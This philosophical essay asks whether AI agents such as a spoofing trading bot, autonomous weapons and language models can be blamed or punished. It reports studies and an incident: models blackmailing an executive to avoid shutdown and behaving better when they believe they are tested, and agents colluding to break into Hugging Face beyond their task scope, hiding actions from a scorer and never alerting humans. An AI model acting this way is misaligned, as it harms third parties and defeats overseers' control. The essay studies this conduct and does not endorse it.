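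A designer might make training less like indoctrination by leaving more of it to chance, for example by selecting a machine's desires at random. Gudmunsen doubts this would help much if the designer had written the list of desires to draw from, and suspects that desires generated entirely at random wouldn't form a coherent agent. In the thesis, Gudmunsen instead recommends letting artificial agents evolve, so that their basic drives come from natural selection, as ours do.

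It isn't obvious why that should matter. Evolution gave humans a liking for sugar and salt and a fear of danger. These drives are unsheddable, meaning that nobody can simply decide to be without them, and we didn't arrange to have them. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exempt them on the ground that no engineer put them there, since they follow Mele in holding that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. So if a single unsheddable drive removed responsibility for everything that results from it, a hungry thief would never be to blame.

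People are presumably responsible despite such drives because they have many drives, values and habits, which can conflict, and they can use some to criticise others. The mercenary who became a peace activist was still drawing on what his upbringing had given him. Some part of it, perhaps an ordinary revulsion at bloodshed, was strong enough to turn him against the rest. A machine could in principle acquire values in training that allowed the same thing, and then it would be hard to see why having been trained should excuse it. The trading agent has no goal except profit, so it can give up spoofing for a more lucrative strategy but not on the grounds that spoofing cheats people.

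## What a machine would need in order to be blameworthy

Even if neither determinism nor having had a designer excuses a machine, the trading agent might still be the wrong kind of thing to blame. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several conditions for blame that it could fail to meet: it must have intended what it did, have known what it was doing, be able to respond to moral reasons, and be conscious. An agent can meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, a two-year-old who pulls the cat's tail is conscious and does it on purpose, but can't yet respond to moral reasons.

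### Intention

If blame responds to ill will, as P. F. Strawson thought, there may be nothing for it to respond to in an agent with no intentions. Market manipulation also depends on intention. Placing a large order and later cancelling it is legal unless the trader meant all along to cancel it, in which case it is spoofing. Nerantzi and Sartor compare this to taking someone's bicycle for a ride, which is theft only if the rider means to keep it.

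Nerantzi and Sartor point out that direct intent in criminal law covers the intermediate results through which someone reaches an aim, as long as the person is aware of those results and wills them. For example, a man who poisons his aunt for her money intends her death, even if he would have been happy to inherit some other way. Nerantzi and Sartor think an AI trader can have this "means–ends" kind of intent, even though its only goal, profit, is not criminal.

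A fake order is a bad trade by itself, since it earns nothing and someone might fill it before the agent can cancel it. An agent that picks whatever it expects to be most profitable will place the order only because it predicts that other traders will react and move the price in favor of its real orders. The price movement is therefore part of the plan, not a side effect. Engineers could check this by telling the agent that other traders now ignore large orders. If it stops placing fake orders at once, it was placing them to get that reaction.

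Some trading programs would fail this check. A simpler kind of learning system keeps a running score of how profitable each action has been in each kind of situation and chooses the action with the best score, without making any predictions about the market. It could also drift into spoofing, but it would keep placing fake orders until repeated losses lowered their score. It is hard to see how such a system could be aware of the effect on other traders, so Nerantzi and Sartor's account seems to fit only agents that plan ahead.

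A charge of manipulation requires intention, but we can blame people for harm they never meant to cause. If a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message, we blame him because he could have watched the road and knew why he should. It isn't clear that the trading agent has any equivalent ability or knowledge.

Intention isn't enough either, because someone who acts with the required intent may have a defence, such as duress. Nerantzi and Sartor also describe a requirement that comes before any question of intent, which is that the defendant must be able to engage in moral reasoning. Some theorists explain this requirement by what a conviction communicates. When a court convicts someone, it tells the public that the person did wrong, so convicting someone who wasn't culpable wrongs and defames them.

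### Knowing what one is doing

Aristotle held that people don't act voluntarily when they don't know the particular circumstances of their action. A nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled bottle has killed the patient, but she isn't to blame if she had no reason to doubt the label.

The trading agent knows some of the relevant facts, at least in the sense that it has and uses the information. It can predict that a large order will move the price. But spoofing is deception, and deceiving people means getting them to believe something false. An agent can predict what other traders will do without representing what they believe, much as a sailor predicts the tide. If this agent does so, it knows that spoofing works but doesn't know that spoofing deceives anyone.

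The trading agent also doesn't know that spoofing is wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether such ignorance is an excuse. Under the law it usually isn't, and a trader who had never heard of the rule against spoofing could still go to prison. Gideon Rosen has argued that moral ignorance does excuse, unless the person is to blame for being ignorant. His example is a slave owner in the ancient Near East who had never met anyone who questioned slavery. On Rosen's view the agent has a strong excuse, because it had only market data to learn from.

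Nomy Arpaly and others give explicit moral beliefs much less weight. They often cite Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is wrong because it is stealing. Most readers admire Huck because he responds to Jim as a person. If he can deserve praise without knowing that his act is right, then perhaps people can deserve blame without knowing that theirs is wrong. Whether they deserve it would depend on whether they respond to what makes the act wrong.

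### Responding to moral reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out the best-known account of this capacity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that actually leads to an action, which they call the mechanism, and ask how it would work if there were good reasons to act differently. The mechanism needs receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons it recognises.

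Fischer and Ravizza demand much more receptivity than reactivity. To be receptive enough, the mechanism has to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of those reasons have to be moral. For example, someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a ticket but has no objection to paying $2,000 hasn't understood prices. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism would, in some possible situation, act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They require so little reactivity because we do blame people who see what they ought to do and don't do it. They also argue that a mechanism that can act on one such reason can act on any of them.

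Alfred Mele doubts this last claim. He describes an agoraphobic man who hasn't left his house in ten years. The man wouldn't go out even for his daughter's wedding next door, but he would if the house were on fire. So he can react to one reason for leaving, and Fischer and Ravizza seem committed to holding him responsible for missing the wedding. That looks wrong, and it suggests their account requires too little reactivity.

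The trading agent would have both capacities to a high degree if they concerned only its own profit. It stops spoofing if the regulator introduces a fine that is larger than the gain and that the agent expects to pay, and it starts again if the regulator withdraws the fine. But if the losses to other traders grow a hundredfold while the fine stays the same, the agent doesn't change its behavior. This is why Nerantzi and Sartor, who follow Fischer and Ravizza on this point, deny that such agents can be blamed.

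An engineer could try to fix this by subtracting other people's losses from the agent's score, so that it would spoof less as the harm grew. Nerantzi and Sartor think that even agents built to comply with moral requirements lack the capacity to respond to moral reasons. Criminal law is partly an attempt to persuade citizens, and these agents can't be persuaded of anything. That seems right about an agent with a fixed formula. If someone pointed out that pinging (placing and cancelling orders to discover what prices others would accept) also takes unfair advantage of people, the agent couldn't consider the point. The objection wouldn't apply to a machine that could follow the argument and change its trading because of it.

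### The psychopath

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a personality marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Psychopaths often understand that they may go to prison, but many seem to lack any sense that another person's pain is a reason to stop. Fischer and Ravizza accept that someone who really can't recognise moral reasons isn't morally responsible. If they are right, the trading agent isn't morally responsible either, for the same reason.

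It isn't clear how many psychopaths fit this description. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair told stories about rule-breaking to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. In some stories a child hurt another child, and in others a child only broke a school rule, such as by talking in class. Most people say hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking wouldn't be. The psychopaths said both would still be wrong. Blair suspected they wanted to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this by telling 109 prisoners in advance how many acts on a list would be wrong even if they were allowed. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts.

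Psychopaths may recognise moral reasons but not care about them, which would make them blameworthy on Fischer and Ravizza's account. Or they may know only what other people call wrong, as an atheist may know which foods a religion forbids. A sorting task can't distinguish between these possibilities. Courts decide cases without settling the question. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American states, excludes from its insanity defence any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

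Matthew Talbert thinks we can blame psychopaths even if they can't recognize moral reasons. A psychopath who hurts someone for fun knows he is causing pain and judges that this doesn't count against doing it. His victim can reasonably resent that judgement as contempt. I don't think this argument does much to support blaming the trading agent, because its calculations don't include other traders' losses at all, so it hasn't judged those losses unimportant.

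### Moral reasons or moral talk

Language models are harder to classify than the trading agent. They have learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, and they can discuss the ethics of spoofing as fluently as a compliance officer. As with the prisoners, this fluency doesn't show whether they follow moral reasons or only know what people say about those reasons.

One way to find out is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the answer changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in a 2025 PNAS paper. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 people in the United States. The models' answers were more altruistic than the people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also showed a stronger bias towards inaction. A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording. Most of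 the models, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a bias towards the word "no" is not the intelligible pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, which looks like receptivity to moral reasons without much reactivity to them.

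In a variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A real victim gives a stronger moral reason to refrain than an imaginary one, so an agent guided by that reason should have blackmailed less often when it thought the situation was real. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a model that behaves well when it expects someone to be checking.

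### Consciousness

Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that no machine can be a moral agent unless it is conscious, meaning that it has inner experiences such as pain. A moral agent has to choose its acts freely and understand the difference between right and wrong, and Himma thinks both require consciousness. On his view, a machine without inner experience could show all the outward signs of deliberation without deliberating. He adds that it makes little sense to hold something to account if it can't experience praise or censure.

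A Canadian case seems to support him. In 1987 Kenneth Parks got up in the night, drove some 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. He said he had been asleep throughout. The jury accepted this and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict. So behaviour as complicated as driving is evidently not enough for blame.

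Neil Levy argues that consciousness matters to responsibility because it makes information available to the whole of a person's mind. A sleepwalker like Parks lacks this access as well as experience. He can steer a car, but his values can't stop him because they aren't brought to bear on what he is doing. If this is why we excuse sleepwalkers, a machine might meet the requirement by checking what it knows about an act against everything it values, whether or not it feels anything.

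Daniel Dennett took a similar approach in a 1997 essay on HAL, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He looked at what HAL can do to judge whether it has the states of mind that a murder charge requires. HAL has beliefs about the astronauts' beliefs. It works out that they plan to disconnect it, and it hides what it knows. Dennett considered this ability to represent other minds a precondition of moral responsibility, and noted that the chess computer Deep Blue didn't have it. He also took seriously possible legal defences for HAL, such as the conflict created by its orders to keep the mission's purpose secret from the crew. A trading agent that responds to other traders without representing their minds is closer to Deep Blue.

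Cogley is more specific. He describes a painless "machine guilt" that registers a wrong and its seriousness, and then changes how the robot morally evaluates what it could do next. He doesn't mind if people refuse to call this guilt.

For Cogley, blame appraises an act as wrong, which is fitting if the robot did wrong. Blame also invites the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault, and a robot with machine guilt could do that by telling its critics that it was revising its evaluations. Cogley concludes that such a robot would deserve blame, but only within its field. A military robot, for example, might be answerable for firing on soldiers who had surrendered, even if it knew nothing about any other part of morality.

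Whether the robot can be blameworthy depends on whether it can recognise a wrong. Cogley discusses a proposal to train a machine on recordings of real and simulated events, with people scoring each possible action as more or less morally correct. The machine might learn what makes an action wrong, or it might only learn to predict the scores. In the second case, its "guilt" would only be a training penalty. Cogley would need evidence that the machine could recognise a wrong that its scorers had overlooked. Himma would still object that a machine without conscious experience can't feel guilty. But if the machine understood the criticism and changed because of it, Himma would have to explain what conscious experience would add to its responsibility, and not just to its capacity to suffer.

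### Guilt as something society ascribes

Simmler and Markwalder (2018) argue in *Guilty Robots?* that this search for inner properties misunderstands how criminal law works. No court can prove that a defendant has free will, but people treat each other as free, and the law builds on that practice. In Simmler and Markwalder's view, legal personhood also rests on social practice. Most Western legal systems already hold corporations criminally responsible, although a corporation has no consciousness of its own.

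The German scholars Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend held that intelligent agents can't be guilty because they aren't aware of their own freedom, don't understand themselves as having a past and a future, and can't grasp rights and obligations. Simmler and Markwalder reply that these, too, are capacities people ascribe to each other.

Simmler and Markwalder think criminal law exists to maintain people's trust in norms. If a bridge collapses, we learn not to rely on bridges of that type, but if a neighbour steals from us, we insist that he shouldn't have done it, and punishment backs up that insistence. On their view, a society could ascribe guilt to a robot only if people had come to hold it to norms as they do the neighbour, so that its offence would weaken the norm unless the law responded. They thought that nobody would yet declare a robot guilty, but that this could change.

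This is a plausible account of when courts will convict machines, but it is less convincing about when a machine deserves blame. Medieval courts tried pigs and ascribed guilt to them, and the trials may well have strengthened the norm against killing, but the pigs weren't guilty. Simmler and Markwalder can reply that they mean the legal concept and are relying on social science instead of moral philosophy. In that case, Gless and Weigend's question is still open as a moral question, even if the law doesn't need to answer it.

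### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

In July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was told to attack one target using one specified weakness. Many of the exercises turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents wrote while doing this. OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the working text that a model produces before it acts.

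The break-in looks intentional in the same way as the spoofing. The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had mistakenly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they reached their answers, and they hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The systems tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and an agent could have several tags. METR didn't have time to check the tags carefully. It also found that many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful, but an agent can intend to break in without knowing what it will find.

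The agents also seem to have known that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found strong evidence that agents often said such things, though it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for them, and it found no case where an agent thought the hacking was part of the task. But knowing that an act is forbidden differs from knowing that it wrongs someone, as talking in class differs from hitting another child. Most of the quoted remarks are about the limits of the task.

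Some agents do go further. One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using the access it had. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher, saying it would be unwanted contact, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. METR concluded that such scruples very rarely limited what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

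Nearly all of these agents were copies of one internal research model, so the transcripts show roughly the same mechanism in hundreds of slightly different situations. This makes them an unusual test of Fischer and Ravizza's account. At least once, the model recognised a moral reason to refuse and acted on it, so it arguably passes their lenient test of reactivity, though Mele's agoraphobic man passes it too. Its receptivity to moral reasons is patchy. An agent that objects to an unwelcome email in the middle of a break-in is recognising moral reasons in a very strange pattern, if it is recognising them at all.

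Unlike the trading agent, these agents weren't simply selfish. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, and wrote about fairness and helping their peers. Gang members can be loyal in this way, and we don't usually excuse them for what they do to outsiders. However, an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain the behaviour without any concern for others.

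Hiding an action is often good evidence of a guilty mind. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that their aim was to fool the scorer, not people, with a few exceptions such as agents that gave harmful files innocent descriptions. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them alerted anyone, and one wrote that reporting the problem wasn't its task.

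All of this assumes that the written reasoning is a fair guide to what produced the behaviour. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested that assumption in 2025 by slipping hints into questions and checking whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the agents in the attack were running the same model. It warned that the summaries might describe the agents too favourably. OpenAI limited how much of the reasoning METR could quote directly, so many of the published remarks are paraphrases.

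The transcripts can't show whether the agents were conscious. Several reacted with great excitement when they discovered the message board, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing would probably produce such words whether or not it felt anything.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, which in Simmler and Markwalder's terms is how people respond to a collapsed bridge.

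## Whether a machine that cannot suffer can be punished

Someone can be to blame for a wrong but impossible to punish, like a murderer who dies before his trial. Cogley's robot with its painless "machine guilt" may be a stranger case, since it could be to blame without ever having been able to suffer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nothing could fit this description. He accepts that guilty people sometimes escape punishment. But he thinks calling someone guilty implies that punishment would be appropriate, so it makes no sense to call a thing guilty if we can't even imagine punishing it.

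### The weapon that bombed surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, knowing the situation and the likely consequences, and it has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

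He thinks someone must be able to answer for every death in a just war. If nobody can, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives can't find out who killed them or why.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

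The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but the more the autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that shells can land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. But a shell makes no choice about where it lands, whereas the autonomous weapon chooses what to attack under orders that influence its choice without determining it. The firm with the trading agent can make a similar defence, since it asked for profit and could not reasonably have foreseen the spoofing.

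Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose reply Cogley discusses, doubt that there always has to be someone to punish. If engineers build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years and a once-in-1,000-years storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow robot weapons on similar terms, if they endanger civilians less than human armies do and the risk is as low as technology permits. Cogley answers that an army might train a battalion of human soldiers well enough to meet both conditions. If one of those soldiers committed a war crime, we would still want to know whether she deserved punishment. Simpson and Müller's approach suits a weapon that malfunctions, but it doesn't help with one that knowingly commits a war crime.

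### Sparrow's test

Sparrow finally considers punishing the machine itself. We could dock its wages if it earned any, restrain it, give it electric shocks through the sensors that detect damage, or destroy it. He admits that this might satisfy our desire for revenge, but he doesn't think it would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. It would be no use telling a grieving relative that the weapon was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears or because it couldn't go online to play chess.

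Sparrow tests whether we have punished a machine by asking how we would feel if it turned out to be the wrong one. Suppose we find out that another weapon nearby dropped the bomb. If we really punished the first one, we should feel that we have seriously wronged it and owe it recompense.

The trading agent fails this test. Suppose a regulator orders its deletion and then discovers that another firm's agent placed the fake orders. The first firm has lost valuable software and will want compensation, but it is hard to see what anyone could owe the agent.

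The test is more convincing than the premise about suffering. In Thomsen's example, the state kills an offender in her sleep, so she never suffers, but we would still be horrified to learn that she was innocent. Punishment apparently has to take away something that matters for the offender's own sake, but the loss need not hurt. Sparrow could widen his premise to include such losses, and the trading agent probably still could not be punished.

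Being able to suffer isn't enough to make someone a fitting subject of punishment either. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them. Children can suffer, but they aren't fit to be punished, because they can't fully understand what they have done or why anyone would punish them for it. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, machines will likewise remain too independent for us to blame their users but not developed enough for us to blame the machines themselves.

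If engineers did build a machine that passed his test, we would have to care about its destruction as much as we care about the death of a soldier. Robot weapons were meant to avoid risking soldiers, so using such a machine would defeat their purpose. A machine that can't suffer would avoid this problem, but it would leave nobody to punish.

*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, points out that armies might want such weapons for other reasons, since more precise weapons willing to sacrifice themselves could kill fewer civilians. That is a fair point, but an army that used these weapons would owe them the same concern it owes its troops. Similarly, if a trading firm's agent could be a victim of unjust punishment, the firm might also wrong it by deleting it when a better one came on the market.

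Nobody knows whether any current AI system can have bad experiences. In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for the features that matter according to each scientific theory of consciousness. But the theories disagree, and Eric Schwitzgebel argued in the same year that we may soon have systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, with no way to tell which theories are right. Even a conscious system might have no experiences that were good or bad for it. Asking the system doesn't settle much, because its developers may have trained it in how to talk about itself. In May 2025, Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 reported apparent distress when users kept making harmful requests. Anthropic later gave the model the ability to end some abusive conversations as a precaution, while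 saying that it was highly uncertain whether the model had any moral status. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 expressed the same uncertainty. None of this is evidence that a program with only market data and a profit score can suffer.

### Cogley's punishment without hurt

Cogley assumes that engineers can build military robots that feel no pain, and he concedes that punishment in the strict sense must be harmful. He therefore uses "punishment*", with an asterisk, for doing to a guilty robot the sort of thing we do to guilty people, such as disabling or destroying it in a way that condemns what it did. If punishment* is an adequate substitute for punishment, he has a way out of Sparrow's dilemma, because a robot with no pain and few aims of its own has little or no moral status and can go to war in a soldier's place.

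Cogley thinks punishment* keeps whatever is defensible about punishment. People defend punishment by saying that it deters, restores trust, communicates condemnation or teaches that certain acts are wrong. If punishing people does these things, punishing* a robot could do them too. We may think punishment has to hurt because people need the pain of guilt to improve. A robot that could improve without pain would give us the same benefit with less moral harm. Or we may simply enjoy seeing wrongdoers suffer, in which case Cogley thinks we should question our reasons for punishing people rather than worry that robots can't suffer.

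A retributivist would say that Cogley has left out a possibility. Hardship might be fitting because the wrongdoer deserves it, whether or not it improves anyone, and a judge can believe this without enjoying the sentence. Kant imagined an island people who decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and said they must first execute the last murderer in their prison so that he gets what his deeds deserve. Many readers find this repellent, but Kant wasn't recommending it because someone would enjoy it. Cogley mentions that philosophers have raised serious doubts about retributivism, but his argument works only if those doubts are correct, and it doesn't show that they are.

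If punishing Cogley's robot would do nobody any good, the robot would be in the same position as Kant's murderer. Cogley could still hold that it deserves blame. But he has given no reason to think that it deserves to lose anything, which is what a retributivist like Kant believes about the murderer.

Whether Cogley has changed the subject therefore depends on what the retributivist thinks wrongdoers deserve. Some retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and punishment* can't make them suffer. Randolph Clarke defends the milder view that blameworthy people deserve to feel guilty, but the guilt he means is also painful. Antony Duff, who thinks punishment communicates censure to the offender, could accept more of what Cogley says, because a robot that understood criticism could at least understand the censure. But Duff also sees punishment as a kind of secular penance, in which offenders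 take on a burden to show that they are sorry. To do penance, a robot would have to give up something it cares about.

Cogley asks why anyone would design a robot to learn from punishment* when it could learn from being told that it had done wrong. He answers that it depends on how closely we want to imitate our treatment of people. This answer creates a problem for him, because painful punishment of people needs a justification, and a common one is that nothing gentler works. If something gentler always works on robots, the only reason left to punish* them is the effect on everyone else.

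### Whether a frustrated goal is a hardship

Perhaps a machine could undergo a hardship without feeling it. Sparrow accepts that intelligent robots will probably have internal states that function like desires, which we could frustrate. An article in Fortune (2015) develops this idea by comparing machines with corporations. Edward Thurlow, a lord chancellor of England, is said to have asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The article replies that people, corporations and intelligent machines all have goals, and that punishments relate to those goals. Prison, for example, takes away the liberty that people want to use.

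*Punishing Robots* describes how deterrence could work on a machine that feels nothing. A commander orders a robot to clear a house of armed fighters, and adds that if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90 per cent chance the mission will count as a failure. If the robot aims only to succeed, it will spare the unarmed people unless its chance of succeeding without killing them falls below about 10 per cent. This example is a good reason to think Sparrow was wrong to suggest that deterrence requires suffering.

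However, something can influence a machine without being a hardship for it. People can be harmed without feeling it. A novelist might want her last book published after her death, and her heirs might burn it. If a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, burning the book harms her even though she never finds out. On that view, an unfeeling machine with desires could be worse off when it doesn't get what it wants. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing AI agents plausibly have desires, and may therefore have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious.

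It is hard to say which goals count as desires. A thermostat has a goal in some sense, but opening a window in January doesn't harm it. The trading agent is far more sophisticated, since it plans ahead and finds new ways to make money, but skill in pursuing a goal doesn't show that success matters to the agent. Its engineers could edit the program so that it tried to lose as much money as possible, and then a fine would help it. If someone rewrote a person's desires like this, we would think they had injured her terribly. A consistent defender of unfelt harm could say that the engineers injure the agent too, because they prevent it from achieving its old goal. But then ordinary software maintenance would be a serious moral matter, and most people would want a better reason to believe that than the fact that the program maximises a number.

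*Punishing Robots* doesn't need to settle this, because it gives up on retribution against unfeeling machines and argues that the loss is small. States often put other goals ahead of retribution, as when the Allies gave Emperor Hirohito of Japan immunity after the Second World War for the sake of peace. The paper argues that if robot weapons save lives, that should also outweigh retribution. This is a reasonable argument about which weapons to allow, but it shows at most that other values can outweigh retribution, which most retributivists already accept.

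### Deletion for death, useful work for community service

Lawyers have gone further in working out what courts could do to a machine. Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposed three models of criminal liability, one of which makes the AI itself directly liable. He relied heavily on a comparison with corporations, and Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* quotes his claim that there is "no substantive legal difference" between holding a corporation criminally liable and holding an AI liable.

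To punish a company, courts need substitutes for the penalties that require a body. Hallevy's chapter *Punishibility of Artificial Intelligence Technology* cites a 1988 case in which a federal court in Virginia decided it could imprison the Allegheny Bottling Company, a Pepsi bottler. The judge had asked the local US marshal whether he could carry out such a sentence. The marshal said he could close the plant and put a guard on it, and that he regularly restrained companies for the bankruptcy court. The judge concluded that imprisonment is a form of restraint that doesn't require a jail.

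Hallevy similarly adapts penalties for AI, as Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) summarise in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. The death penalty becomes deletion, and community service or a fine becomes work for the benefit of the community. Imprisonment is harder to adapt. An interviewee in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* suggests that it would mean stopping a robot from doing its useful daily tasks, but thinks community service would work better.

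These translations preserve what the authorities do, but not always what makes it a hardship. Death is bad for a person who would otherwise have had good years ahead. Deletion stops the trading agent permanently (if nobody kept a backup), but we have no reason to think more trading would have been good for it. Ungless and colleagues also point to evidence that people don't see turning a machine off as inherently harmful to it, so the public might not regard deletion as a punishment either.

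Community service takes up a person's free time, and they may find the work tedious or humiliating. If a court lent the trading agent to a public pension fund for six months, the agent would trade for profit as before, and only the firm would be worse off. Switching it off for six months would be no better as a punishment. A prisoner misses half a year with his children, but the agent would resume trading at different prices.

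The comparison with corporations hides this difficulty. When a marshal closes a bottling plant, the company's owners lose money and its workers may lose their jobs. The punishment may be unfair to some of these people, but they can all suffer from it. The trading agent contains no such people, and the firm's owners are separate from it.

Hallevy is more cautious about his proposals than his reputation suggests, though critics have called them poorly thought out. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) says that perhaps no machine should be criminally liable, at least yet. He thinks the "odd consequence" of machine liability is inevitable unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law. His argument is about what those definitions imply, and a court could apply them and sentence a machine without the machine undergoing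 any hardship.

### A thousand copies

Even if engineers one day build a trading agent that can suffer and be blameworthy, a court might still have trouble identifying the offender. Ungless and colleagues ask what "the accused" would be when an AI is distributed or exists in different versions. This is difficult to answer even in a simple case. Suppose a firm runs one model as a thousand copies, each with its own trading account. On Tuesday one copy spoofs the market. On Wednesday the engineers retrain the model to stop spoofing and replace every copy with the new version.

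The copy that placed the fake orders is the most natural culprit, but if the firm shuts down its copies every evening, that copy existed for only one trading day and can no longer be punished.

The other 999 copies seem to be innocent. John Locke wrote that it would be wrong to punish one twin for what his brother did without his knowledge, just because nobody could tell them apart. The copies are more alike than any twins, and each would probably have spoofed in the same market conditions, but we don't normally punish people for what they would have done. An official who would have taken a bribe if offered one isn't guilty of bribery. Similarly, hundreds of OpenAI's agents never joined the attack on Hugging Face. Deactivating the model they shared with the attackers was a sensible precaution, but if OpenAI had meant it as a punishment, it would have punished those agents too.

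We might instead blame the model, meaning the stored file that every copy runs. But a file does nothing until someone runs it, so it is more like a set of instructions than an agent. The case for blaming the model would be stronger if the copies pooled everything they learned and used it to update the model throughout the day. The copies might then be parts of one large agent, and blaming a single copy would be as pointless as blaming a thief's left hand. The number of offenders could therefore depend on whether the firm had set up its servers to pool learning in this way.

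Derek Parfit asked a question about people that also applies to the retrained model. In his example, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thought the old man might no longer deserve punishment, because so little connected his mind with the young man's. Retraining might change a model as much in one night. It might also change very little, leaving the model more like a man who has given up drinking than like a stranger. Either way, the new model may not remember Tuesday, whereas the old man remembers the brawl and can confess to it. A training penalty meant as punishment has the same problem, because engineers usually apply it to the stored model, which changes later versions but not the copy that misbehaved.

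The engineers have probably kept a backup of the old version. If the version that spoofed still deserves its penalty, a strict retributivist has some reason to restart it just to punish it, which few people would want to do. Or suppose someone duplicated the guilty copy just after it spoofed. Both duplicates remember placing the orders, and neither has a better claim to be the offender. If each receives the full sentence, one offence leads to twice as much hardship. If they split the sentence, an offender can reduce its punishment by copying itself. Punishing only one would be arbitrary. Courts have never had to solve this problem because human offenders can't be duplicated.

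A regulator who only wants to prevent spoofing can ignore most of these questions. She needs to know which systems are likely to spoof. Before the retraining, all thousand copies were, so it made sense to replace them all. If the retraining worked, she has no reason to do anything more to the new version. She does need to know which version each firm is running and whether anyone could restart the old one, which is one reason some lawyers want AI agents to have registered identities. But she can treat guilty and innocent copies alike only because we have assumed retraining doesn't hurt them. If it did, she would be hurting 999 agents for something they hadn't done.

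## How punishment controls behaviour, in people and in machines

Suppose the regulator sets aside what the trading agent deserves and only wants less spoofing. Punishment can reduce offending by incapacitation, deterrence or reform. A burglar in prison can't break into houses. Other burglars who hear about his sentence may decide against their next break-in, and he may come out with a trade and no wish to go back to burglary. One effect can occur without the others. A long sentence for someone who would never have offended again protects nobody from him, but it may still deter other people.

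### What each method needs from its target

A threat works only on an agent that forms expectations. The agent has to find out about the penalty, predict that an act may lead to it, count it as a loss, and be able to do something else. A program that buys a share whenever the price falls to a set level does none of this. Nerantzi and Sartor call such a program a "reflex" agent, because its rules lead straight from what it detects to what it does. A fine will not change its orders unless someone rewrites the rules.

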